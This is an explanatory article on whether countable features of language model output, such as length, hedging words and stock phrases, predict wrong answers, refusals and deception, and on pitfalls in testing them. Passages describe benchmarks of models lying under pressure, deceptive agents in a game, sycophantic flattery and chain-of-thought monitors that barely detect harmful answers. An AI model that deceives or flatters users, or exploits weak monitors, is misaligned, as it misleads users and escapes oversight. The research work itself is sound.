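# Surface Features of Language Model Output as Signs of Failure, and Whether They Survive Optimization

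## What surface markers are and which failures they are used to find

A surface marker is a feature of a text that a person or a program can count without judging whether the content is true. Examples include length, the share of hedging words such as "might", the share of verbs and the presence of a stock phrase. Researchers look for these features in the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hoping that some of them accompany the models' failures.

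Suppose a user gives a model a scientific paper and asks how large its dataset is. The model correctly replies "3,029". On a second attempt, it replies that the paper appears to describe a very large dataset, probably above 5,000 examples, though the exact number might depend on how one counts. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) reports a model that answered this question with "It is very large"; the rest of the second answer is invented for illustration.

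A reader who can't check an answer against its source can still learn something from the wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time, and answers without one were wrong 40% of the time. A hedge is therefore a reason to trust an answer less, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

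Readers also judge answers by their style, sometimes wrongly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people saw a model's answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length brought no gain in accuracy. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, which used questions about scientific papers, short answers contained on average 63% of the words of the correct answer, and long ones 42%. The tasks differ, since the models in the first study wrote explanations and those in the second were told to be brief, but trusting longer answers would have misled readers on the second task. People may notice errors best in answers of medium length. In an experiment with 24 participants, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues,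 2026) tested whether readers noticed false conclusions planted in a model's answers. They caught an estimated 54% in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones, with wide margins of error.

### The main families of markers

Length can be counted in words or in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, but deciding which text to count is difficult. Many models write a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) while working toward an answer, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* that published token totals can merge the trace with the answer. Calling an answer too long also requires a standard, and few everyday questions allow one as clear as the one Zhang and colleagues used. They kept only questions with a correct answer of one to three tokens, told the models to be as concise as possible, and classed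 anything longer than three tokens as verbose.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, and a booster is one that strengthens it. They are usually counted with a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list that includes "might", "perhaps", "seem" and "unclear" as hedges and "clearly" and "definitely" as boosters. Its program matches whole words and skips a match if "not" or "never" appears in the three words before it, so "not clearly" does not count as confidence. Longer lists find more hedges and boosters but also miscount more words. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) counts both per 100 words of text and finds a less consistent pattern for boosters, possibly because its list includes "so", "right", "too" and "well", which are mostly used for other purposes.

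Alternatively, people can classify the whole answer. Two raters working for Sadi and colleagues sorted answers into hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally", and also any plain statement) and assertive ("definitely"). "Likely" is a hedge on the word list above but not under this scheme, so two studies can report hedging rates for the same model that aren't comparable. The categories are also hard to apply consistently, even with written definitions. The raters agreed only moderately at first, and reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

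Another family of markers measures word classes. Verb density is the number of verbs divided by the number of words. Lexical density is the share of words that carry content (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs) rather than grammar. Changing "the committee decided" to "the committee's decision" replaces a verb with a noun, which lowers verb density but leaves lexical density about the same. Linguists call such nouns nominalizations. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compared model and human prose on 66 countable features, a set devised by the linguist Douglas Biber that includes nominalizations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used them about twice as often as the human writers did.

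The markers that ordinary users notice first are stock phrases, such as praise for a routine question, a closing offer of more help, or the word "delve". Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that is only weakly tied to what the occasion requires. Frequency alone cannot establish a tic, because a technical term may recur when the subject requires it. They also distinguish tics from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Counting compliments with a program is not enough to identify sycophancy, because someone still has to check whether the user's plan deserved them.

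### Errors, refusals and deception

The simplest failure is a wrong answer, whether from a false fact or faulty reasoning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reserve the word "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in day-month format, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Each answer was five characters long and unhedged, the opposite of the pattern in the dataset example. The same model also failed at a task that required no outside knowledge. Over ten trials, it counted two or three Ds in the word "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

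A reply can fail to answer a question without being an error, as when it rightly asks for a missing detail. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, raters had marked many replies like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as incorrect. A later audit moved 247 replies that only asked for clarification or declined to answer into a separate category. Without that correction, sensible requests for clarification would have counted as wrong answers containing "I'm not sure", and hedging would have looked like a better sign of error than it was.

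Refusal is a failure only when the request was legitimate. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the small model that Apple lets developers use on its devices. It refused 57 of 310 harmless requests to summarize a text, while three comparable models refused none. But when a question rested on a false premise, such as the existence of something fictitious, the model accepted the premise and confidently made up an answer 69% of the time. The same refusal would be a failure on the first task and correct on the second, so after a program detects a refusal, someone must still judge the request.

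Not all refusals look like refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy covering 16 models, classifies 22–34% of the noncompliant responses from Alibaba's Qwen models as implicit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often wrote an alternative to what the user had requested rather than offering to write one. None of the 16 models hedged in the refusals that the study coded, so hedging was not a marker of refusal there, though it may still be a marker of error.

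From here on, deception means a model saying something it has reason to treat as false. Applying this definition requires a way to establish what the model treats as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give the model a prompt with an incentive to misstate a fact. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms and take a consistent reply as the model's belief. They count a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief. When the neutral replies conflict with one another, they record no belief and therefore no lie.

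Suppose a model says the US poverty rate for 2020 was 4%, when the true figure was 11.4%. It has made an error if it also answers 4% to the neutral question, but has deceived if it answers 11.4% there. The false sentence can be identical in both cases, so no count taken from that sentence alone could distinguish error from deception. A marker of deception can at best detect a difference in how models tend to write when they deceive.

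Whether a model can intend anything is an open question, and definitions of lying and deception treat intent differently. Ren and colleagues include intent to mislead in their definition of lying, but they build it into the test scenarios and do not check for it in each reply. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a definition from research on animals that leaves intent out and requires only that a misrepresentation can bring about some behavior in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. Another distinction is more useful for boosters. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate separately how likely an answer was to be true (belief) and how firmly they could defend it (commitment). In deceptive answers, commitment tended to exceed belief. A booster such as "definitely" might reflect either one.

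### Why people reach for markers

Surface markers are attractive mainly because they take so little computation. Counting the words in an answer doesn't require running the model again. A well-known alternative has the model answer the same question several times and treats disagreement as a warning, which takes several times the computation but works better. Pandey and colleagues compared the two by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher on the marker than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is chance). Consistency across five samples reached 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics, while the length of a single answer reached 0.51 and 0.68. Length is still tempting for a developer whose app runs on a phone, where computation is limited.

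Surface markers also require only the model's output text. Other methods need the model's internal activations or the probabilities it assigns to its words, and many users of commercial systems can see neither. For example, the service that hosted Sadi and colleagues' models returned empty probability fields on every call, so they had only the text to work with. Anyone can also read a hedge and dispute it, which is not true of a pattern of activations.

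Success at detecting deception from surface markers is poor evidence that they can also detect ordinary errors. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a game in which players talk to two AI agents and try to identify the deceptive one. Players were right 56.6% of the time, while a simple statistical model using word count and the rates of hedges, question marks and ellipses was right 75.6% of the time on the same sessions. Picking the agent that used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to separate right from wrong answers using 15 visible features of confident answers, including length and hedging, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.55. Their classifier judged single short answers, without a second agent for comparison.

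### How training shapes the text

Surface markers depend on how a model was trained. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. The resulting model continues documents and has little tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the deadline for a gambling law. Developers next train the model on sample conversations so that it learns to reply to a question and stop.

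The next stage is preference training, in which people, or models in their place, compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and then adjust the language model to produce outputs that score higher. When people make the judgments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style and calls its reward at best a proxy for what developers want. One known flaw is length bias, a preference for longer or shorter text even when the content is equally good.

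The newest stage of training is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A program tests the model's code, or compares its final number with the known solution, and rewards success. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that after pretraining, imitation teaches form, preference training teaches taste as judged by a trained model, and checkable tasks teach judgment.

Errors can arise at more than one stage of training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later stages could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then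 earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Any training reward that scores answers this way likewise favors a confident tone where a hedge would help the reader.

Much of the style also develops after pretraining. Reinhart and colleagues compared pretrained Llama 3 models with versions further trained to follow instructions. The pretrained models used most grammatical features at close to human rates, and the noun-heavy style appeared in the instruction-trained versions. How often a marker appears in a model's output therefore depends partly on that model's training, and the next version may write differently while making the same mistakes.

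### Describing, selecting and training

Researchers can use a marker in three ways. The first is to describe existing outputs without changing them or the model, for instance by reporting that a model's wrong answers are longer than its right ones.

Selection uses the marker to decide which output someone sees. In a system built by Zhang and colleagues, a weaker model answers first, and a stronger model takes over if the answer exceeds three tokens. On questions about scientific papers, pairing Mistral 7B with GPT-4o reduced the share of verbose answers from 64% for Mistral alone to 17%. Selection changes neither model, but the answers users see are no longer a representative sample of what the models write.

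In training, the marker becomes part of the score that the model learns to raise, and the model itself changes. This can happen without developers intending it, because if the people comparing outputs prefer long answers, length becomes part of the reward. The optimization pressure on a measure is the degree to which selection or training favors outputs that score well on it.

Nearly all the evidence that markers track failure comes from description. The central question is whether it carries over to the other two uses, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Zhang and colleagues found that models were less certain when they wrote long answers. They suggest that when no informative word stands out as the next choice, the model falls back on a safe one, such as the start of the user's question, and then has to finish the sentence. If length is a by-product of uncertainty in this way, a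 reward for brevity could shorten answers without reducing the uncertainty or the errors. Similarly, in the self-ratings that Asad and colleagues collected, training on preferences could raise a model's stated commitment to its deceptive answers without a matching rise in its stated belief that they were true.

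## How to measure a marker and test whether it predicts failure

The first step in testing a marker is to decide which outputs failed. The next steps are to count the marker, adjust the count for text length, score how well it separates failures from successes, and look for other explanations of the result. Each step has typical mistakes, many of which make a marker seem better at predicting failure than it is.

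### Deciding which outputs failed

The label "failure" has to come from something other than the style of the text. A program can compare a number with an answer key or run the tests for a piece of code, and neither check depends on wording. Style is more likely to affect the label when another language model grades the outputs, which is common because it is cheap. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether such judges are swayed by hedges and boosters that don't affect an output's correctness. Most of the models were swayed, and they penalized hedges most, while human judges went by correctness. A judge like that would make hedged answers seem to fail more often even if hedging had no connection with accuracy.

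Human raters can share a mistake too. Sadi and colleagues' two raters gave the same correctness label to 92.5% of the answers they both scored, yet both had marked requests for clarification as errors, including all 19 in their shared sample. High agreement shows only that the raters applied the same rule. Comparing a sample of labels with the written definitions shows whether it was the right one. Random labeling errors do less harm, since they tend to make a real marker look weaker.

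### Counting the marker

Length can be measured in words or tokens, and the two can give different results. Models from different developers split text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph can have different token counts. Numbers, code and rare names also take more tokens per word than ordinary prose. Words are therefore the better unit for comparing models, while tokens are better for comparing outputs of one model or checking a limit. Mixing the two can mislead. Sadi and colleagues counted words but capped each reply at 8,192 tokens, and four replies from one model hit the cap without returning any text. Those replies have a length of zero words, even though the model generated the maximum number of tokens. The researchers treated them as non-answers and excluded them from the error rates.

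Measuring hedges and boosters usually requires a word list, and the results depend heavily on the matching rules. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* matches only whole words, so "maybe" is not counted as "may". It also ignores capitalization, so the month of May counts as a hedge. "Appeared" counts as a hedge even in "she appeared in court", while "I'm not sure" does not count because none of its words is on the list.

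The negation filter also misses some cases because it checks only the three words before a match. In "this is not something I can definitely confirm", the "not" is four words back, so the program counts "definitely" as a booster even though the sentence expresses doubt.

The best way to catch a bad word list is to read a sample of its matches. The same researchers considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but left them out after reading 200 random occurrences and finding no hedges. About two-thirds were plain assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable". The researchers warn that these choices suit explanations of moral verdicts and may not suit other subjects.

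Measuring verb density requires a part-of-speech tagger, a program that uses context to decide whether a word such as "run" is a noun or a verb. The usual mistake is not specifying what counts as a verb. Reinhart and colleagues quote this 13-word sentence by GPT-4o: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." Its verb density is 0.08 if only "dances" counts, but 0.23 if the participles "leaning" and "evading" count too. The choice can change a comparison between writers, because GPT-4o used clauses of this kind at 5.3 times the human rate. Whether helper verbs count also matters, since "has been running" can be counted as one verb or three. Code, formulas and bullet points are also harder to tag because they contain few complete sentences.

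### Adjusting for length

A raw count of hedges grows with the length of the text. If wrong answers are longer, they will contain more hedges even when every sentence is equally cautious, so the count will only measure length. Dividing by the number of words removes most of this effect. Two hedges are a rate of 4 per 100 words in a 50-word answer, but only 0.5 per 100 words in a 400-word answer.

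Rates become erratic in very short texts. For example, "Probably Paris" has 50 hedges per 100 words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* excludes explanations of fewer than 20 words for this reason, but the same rule would exclude most answers to simple factual questions. For those, it makes more sense to record whether an answer contains any hedge, as Sadi and colleagues did. That measure also depends on length. If every sentence has a 5% chance of containing a hedge, a one-sentence answer contains one 5% of the time and a 20-sentence answer 64% of the time.

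Some studies combine the counts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* subtracts the number of hedges from the number of boosters and divides by the number of words. A single score is convenient, but an explanation with five hedges and five boosters gets the same score as one with neither, so reporting the two rates separately as well is useful.

Even when length is measured accurately, it can depend on something unrelated to failure, such as who is asking. Sadi and colleagues asked 50 medical questions with and without a statement of who was asking. Answers averaged 188 words for an anonymous user, 259 for a patient and 268 for a physician. A rule that flagged answers longer than 220 words would flag the average answer to a patient but not the average answer to an anonymous user, although the questions were the same.

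### From hedging rates to predictions

The hedging results from Sadi and colleagues show how to turn a difference in rates into a prediction. The questions came from existing tests of general and specialist knowledge. In the version with a key detail missing, for example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers registered their hypotheses before scoring began, and the raters could not see which model had written an answer. Excluding refusals and requests for clarification, the models gave about 1,170 answers, and 44% of them were wrong.

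Among the wrong answers, 24.7% contained a hedge. Among the right ones, 11.1% did. Scaled to 1,000 answers, this gives the following counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 109 | 62 | 171 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 334 | 495 | 829 | 40% |
| All answers | 443 | 557 | 1,000 | 44% |

In the first row, 24.7% (109) of the 443 wrong answers contain a hedge, as do 11.1% (62) of the 557 right answers. So 64% of the hedged answers (109 of 171) are wrong. The 24.7% is the chance that a wrong answer contains a hedge, though people often misread it as the chance that a hedged answer is wrong.

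The 64% also depends on how often the models fail overall. Suppose the two hedging rates stay the same but only 10% of answers are wrong. Then 1,000 answers include 25 wrong ones with a hedge and 100 right ones with a hedge. A hedged answer is still about twice as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one (20% versus 9%), but four out of five hedges are false alarms. To interpret a marker from a published study, readers need to know the failure rate in their own setting.

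AUROC doesn't depend on the failure rate, so it is useful for comparing studies. Calculating it here means pairing each wrong answer with each right one and checking which contains a hedge. Only the wrong answer does in 22% of pairs (0.247 × 0.889), and only the right answer does in 8% (0.753 × 0.111). The remaining 70% are ties, because both answers contain a hedge or, far more often, neither does. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56, which is slightly lower because their score also ranks assertive answers below plain ones.

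The AUROC is this close to chance, despite the gap of 64% to 40%, because only 17% of answers contain a hedge. Three-quarters of the wrong answers have no hedge, and this measure can't separate them from unhedged right answers. Even if the models had never hedged a right answer, the AUROC would have reached only 0.62.

The missing details could have created part of this link, since answers to incomplete questions were both more often wrong and more often hedged. But the AUROC is 0.57 for the complete questions alone and 0.55 for the incomplete ones alone, so the link doesn't come from mixing the two. To account for differences in difficulty between questions, the researchers fitted a statistical model that gave each question and each language model its own baseline. The odds of a hedge were still 2.45 times as high in wrong answers as in right ones. Hedging therefore seems to be a real but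 weak sign of error in this study. Many other markers have not been tested this way.

### Separating difficult tasks from failed attempts

Task difficulty is the confound most likely to make a useless marker look predictive. Suppose an agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It fails once on the easy task, where its outputs are about 200 words long, and nine times on the hard one, where they are about 800. Within each task, failed and successful attempts differ in length only by chance.

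There are ten failures and ten successes overall, which makes 100 pairs:

| Failed attempt from | Successful attempt from | Pairs | Pairs in which the failure is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 on average |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 on average |

The failed attempt is longer in 90 of the 100 pairs, so the pooled AUROC, calculated over all attempts together, is 0.90. Comparing attempts only with others at the same task gives an AUROC of 0.50. In this example, length identifies the hard task perfectly but is no better than chance at predicting which attempts at that task will fail.

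The relation between the two numbers is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = *w* × within-task AUROC + (1 − *w*) × cross-task AUROC

Here *w* is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. In the example, *w* is 18 out of 100, and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. In real data *w* is far smaller, because attempts at each added task can be paired with attempts at all the others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 0.07% of pairs came from the same task in data with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each. A pooled AUROC on such data almost entirely measures how well a marker tells tasks apart.

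Their study, from October 2026, analyzes more than 160,000 recorded runs, mostly of programming agents. On the largest set, 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models, they scored each run by how often the same model had failed at the same task on its other attempts. This score uses nothing from the run itself, and its pooled AUROC was 0.945. For the within-task comparison, they gave every attempt at a task the same score, so the result was exactly 0.50. A classifier that used features of the run, including message lengths, repetition, error words and vocabulary from the first five turns, reached 0.69 pooled and 0.54 within task.

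They tested length on its own in a set where one model had attempted each of 500 tasks ten times. When all the runs were pooled, three simple measures of a run's length so far predicted failure better than a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. When runs were compared only with others on the same task, the length measures scored 0.502 to 0.503, almost the same as in the invented example.

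Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also point out that predictions from static properties of a task, known before any run begins, had already reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software bugs. Published systems that monitor agents while they work do not score much higher, reporting 0.85 to 0.94 on various benchmarks. The 0.841 comes from *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026), whose predictor used the correct solution and the tests as well as the description of the bug. Nobody has the correct solution to a new task, and with the description alone the predictor reached 0.786. Knowing only how often each agent succeeds on average gave 0.718, so much of the score reflects which agents are strong. None of these three scores required the output being judged.

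Studies of programming agents also show how differences in task difficulty can reverse a conclusion. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found the same pattern for all 19 agents they studied when they compared each agent's failures with its own successes across tasks. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. This comparison is also confounded, because the agents that succeed may be better agents that also happen to work longer. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs by the same agent on the same task, the early length signal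 disappeared.

Run length can also bias the test in another way. Some studies evaluate a monitor after the first quarter of a run, but that point depends on the run's final length, which isn't known until the run is over. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one published monitor and measured an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark, but 0.57 at a fixed turn that gave it a similar number of turns to use. Final length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.61, and the 25% mark had leaked some of that information into the test.

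Problem difficulty also confounds these tests in mathematics. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) predicted whether an answer by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was correct from the results of other attempts at the same problem, without looking at the answer or its reasoning trace. The AUROC was 0.873 across 192,315 answers. Bulut also rebuilt a published method that predicts success from a model's internal activations after four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 when problems were pooled and 0.496 within problems. The method's original test used one attempt per problem. With only one attempt per problem, *w* is zero, so a pooled score cannot show that a method detects anything about the individual attempt.

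### Checking a classifier by shuffling labels

The same problem affects classifiers that count words, because words reveal the topic. *bert is only very slightly better than regex as a cot monitor*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, gives an easy way to check for it. The experiment used a version of the open model Qwen3-32B that had been trained on bad medical advice and, as a result, sometimes gave harmful answers on other subjects. The model answered legal and security questions six times each, and only the questions that had produced both harmful and acceptable answers were kept. The experiment then tested whether a simple classifier could predict the kind of answer from the words and two-word phrases in the reasoning trace.

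The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.591. To find out where that came from, the author shuffled the labels among the answers to each question and trained the classifier again. If 78% of the answers to a question about painkillers were harmful, 78% still carried that label after the shuffle, but which ones carried it was random. This removed any link between the wording of an individual answer and its label, leaving only the differences between questions. The classifier still scored 0.569. Shuffling the labels across all questions lowered the score to 0.5.

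Most of the small advantage over chance therefore came from topics that tended to produce harmful answers. The remaining advantage was 0.022, which the author puts at about 2.8 standard errors, so it may be real but is too small to be very useful. A large language-based classifier, ModernBERT, did little better at 0.599. This is a small experiment on one model, and its main value is the method, which anyone with several answers per question can copy.

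### When difficulty is useful information

A marker that only tracks difficulty can still be useful. A reader with a single answer to an unfamiliar question doesn't know how hard the question is, so a sign that it is hard is a reason to check the answer. Such a marker can also help decide where to use computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated agents with a fixed computation budget. An agent that started with tasks that took it little computation and that another model had usually solved completed up to 3.5 times as many tasks as an agent that took them in order.

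Stopping runs that look likely to fail, by contrast, requires information about the run in progress. In the same simulations, it became worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors tested in the paper reached 0.50 to 0.55.

Choosing the best of several answers to one question also requires a within-task signal, because the question is equally difficult for every candidate. Preference training requires one too when it compares replies to the same prompt. A marker with a pooled AUROC of 0.90 and a within-task AUROC of 0.50 would add only noise or a change in style in either case.

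### The tests a marker should pass

The within-task test needs several attempts at each task and can only use tasks with both failures and successes. The result is the average of the AUROCs calculated separately for each of these tasks, with more weight on tasks that have more failure–success pairs. The attempts also have to differ from one another. Sadi and colleagues removed the randomness from their models' answers, which was sensible for comparing two versions of a question, but repeated attempts under that setting would mostly have produced the same text. If the marker is a trained classifier, all attempts at the same task should be kept together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the classifier may just learn to recognize the task.

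A within-task AUROC near 0.50 is informative only if the sample is large enough. With 142 usable tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could reliably detect an AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but could have missed a weaker signal, so they describe the early signal as weak rather than absent. In the Llama 3 set, the signal grew during a run, with the within-task AUROC rising from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten among runs that lasted at least ten turns.

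The marker should then work on models that were not used to choose it. Across 17 models, the same researchers found that failures within tasks became harder to predict as the models became more capable. Their classifier scored 0.832 on the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 on the two strongest. A marker that works well on a small, cheap model may therefore fail on the one people use. Models also differ in how often they hedge wrong answers. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 61% of the wrong answers from Gemma 4 31B had no hedge, compared with 83% of those from Nemotron 3 Super. Even if neither model ever hedged a right answer, the presence of a hedge would predict failure with an AUROC of at most about 0.70 for Gemma and 0.59 for Nemotron.

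Markers can also be tested on new domains, where word-based ones often do worse. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measured how often seven models were right when they used a given hedge. These accuracy rates stayed stable on new questions from the same dataset but not on questions from other datasets, because the models' preferences for particular phrases changed with the material. Reinhart and colleagues found a similar drop when distinguishing human from AI-written text. Their classifiers were 93–98% accurate when trained on one collection of text and tested on a similar one, but accuracy fell sharply on scientific abstracts written by a different model.

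The ranking of uncertainty phrases by confidence may carry over to a new domain. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that this ranking stayed fairly stable across datasets for most models, although the internal confidence behind each phrase shifted. If "possibly" goes with lower confidence than "probably" in one domain, it is likely to do so in the next. But the error rate for "possibly" has to be measured again in the new domain, and so does any cutoff for flagging an answer.

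## Length as a sign of error

A language model's wrong answers are usually longer than its right ones, both in one-phrase replies and in reasoning traces of several thousand words. Whether length helps in judging an answer depends on why this happens, and the four main explanations lead to different predictions.

### Why wrong answers might be longer

The simplest explanation is that hard problems take more steps and are easier to get wrong, which is the confound described in the previous section. If that is the whole explanation, length won't predict which of several attempts at the same problem will fail. Length should also be a weak predictor of error on tasks where the hard cases don't need extra steps.

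Traces don't always grow with difficulty, however, and *Performative Thinking?* (2025) questions the common assumption that they do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data, not how much computation it needs. It also reports that reasoning effort drops on the most complex problems, even when the model has tokens left. On those problems, short traces rather than long ones could be the sign of error.

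A model may also write more because it is uncertain. It may list several candidate answers, repeat the question or keep rechecking its work. The same model can find a clear way to solve a problem on one attempt and not on the next, so if uncertainty does add length, the longer of the two attempts should be more likely to fail.

Another possibility is overthinking, in which the model keeps reasoning after it could already have given the right answer. Often this only wastes computation, but sometimes the model switches to a wrong answer. In those cases, stopping the trace at the right point would have produced a correct answer.

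Finally, some outputs never finish. A model can repeat the same passage until it hits the token limit, and an output without a final answer usually counts as wrong. A few such outputs can greatly raise the average length of wrong answers. If they explain the link between length and error, that link should weaken when researchers exclude outputs that hit the limit or compare medians instead of averages.

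### Verbose answers to short questions

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found the link in answers that should have been only a few words long. They coined the term "verbosity compensation" for answers that stay needlessly long after a request to be concise, and tested 14 models on five sets of questions. The gap on questions about scientific papers, described earlier, was the largest on average. On the other four sets, concise answers scored about 9 to 13 points higher than verbose ones. Concise answers did better in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set. The largest exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash on questions about books and film scripts, where verbose answers scored 9.4 points higher.

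The scoring method counts how many words of the correct answer appear in the response and deducts nothing for extra words. If anything, this favors long answers, so it can't explain the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also read verbose answers that were not fully correct and found five patterns: being vague, repeating the question, listing several candidate answers, adding unnecessary detail, and adding unnecessary formatting. As an example of listing candidates, a model asked what costumes the teenagers in a story had to wear replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the correct answer was bunny costumes. The mix of patterns depended on the material. Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly repeated the question on a test of general knowledge and mostly listed candidates on the scientific papers.

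Listing candidates looks like a sign of uncertainty, which fits the earlier finding that the models were less certain when they wrote long answers. But that finding comes from comparing different questions. Hard questions could have caused the uncertainty, the length and the errors, so the results don't separate the effects of uncertainty from those of difficulty.

### Longer traces in mathematics and chemistry

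Longer output is also linked to error in reasoning models, which put most of their text into the trace. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested published reasoning models on six mathematics benchmarks. Longer responses were more often wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Responses close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, as expected for unfinished outputs. But longer responses were also more often wrong among those that finished well below the limit, so cut-offs explain only part of the trend.

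Difficulty could explain much of the rest, because Hochlehnert and colleagues combined benchmarks that are not equally hard. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 85% of the problems in MATH-500 but 22% of those in the AIME 2025 competition. They recommend using length to spot failures among several answers to the same question, but their comparison pools answers to different questions, so it doesn't test that use.

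Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MolecularIQ*, found the same pattern in chemistry. Their benchmark has 5,111 questions about molecular structure, such as how many rings a molecule contains, and a program computes the exact answers. They tested 38 models, and each of the ten best gave longer answers on average when it was wrong. They interpret the extra length as a sign of confusion.

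But more reasoning generally raised accuracy. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 26.5% at medium reasoning effort and 47.5% at high effort. Long traces can therefore accompany errors without causing them, and a developer who shortened every trace might well get more wrong answers.

Runaway outputs could inflate the averages in the chemistry study, but they are less of a concern in *U-Space* (2026) because it compares medians, which a few endless loops would barely move. On four benchmarks, with three models pooled, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one. The lengths of right and wrong traces still overlapped substantially, so length is a poor guide to whether a single answer is right. Some of the variation in length on trivia questions came from the models' different usual lengths, so a cutoff chosen for one model may not suit another.

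### Differences between models

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, give the most detailed comparison of models. Four reasoning models attempted 150 problems from MATH-500 three times each. The researchers sorted each model's 450 traces by length, divided them into ten groups of 45 and measured the accuracy of each group:

| Length group | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-7B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
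|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 80.0% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 71.1% | 84.4% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 91.1% | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 84.4% | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| 6 | 84.4% | 68.9% | 73.3% | 75.6% |
| 7 | 84.4% | 73.3% | 75.6% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 80.0% | 75.6% | 66.7% | 75.6% |
| 9 | 62.2% | 51.1% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| 10 (longest) | 44.4% | 24.4% | 73.3% | 84.4% |

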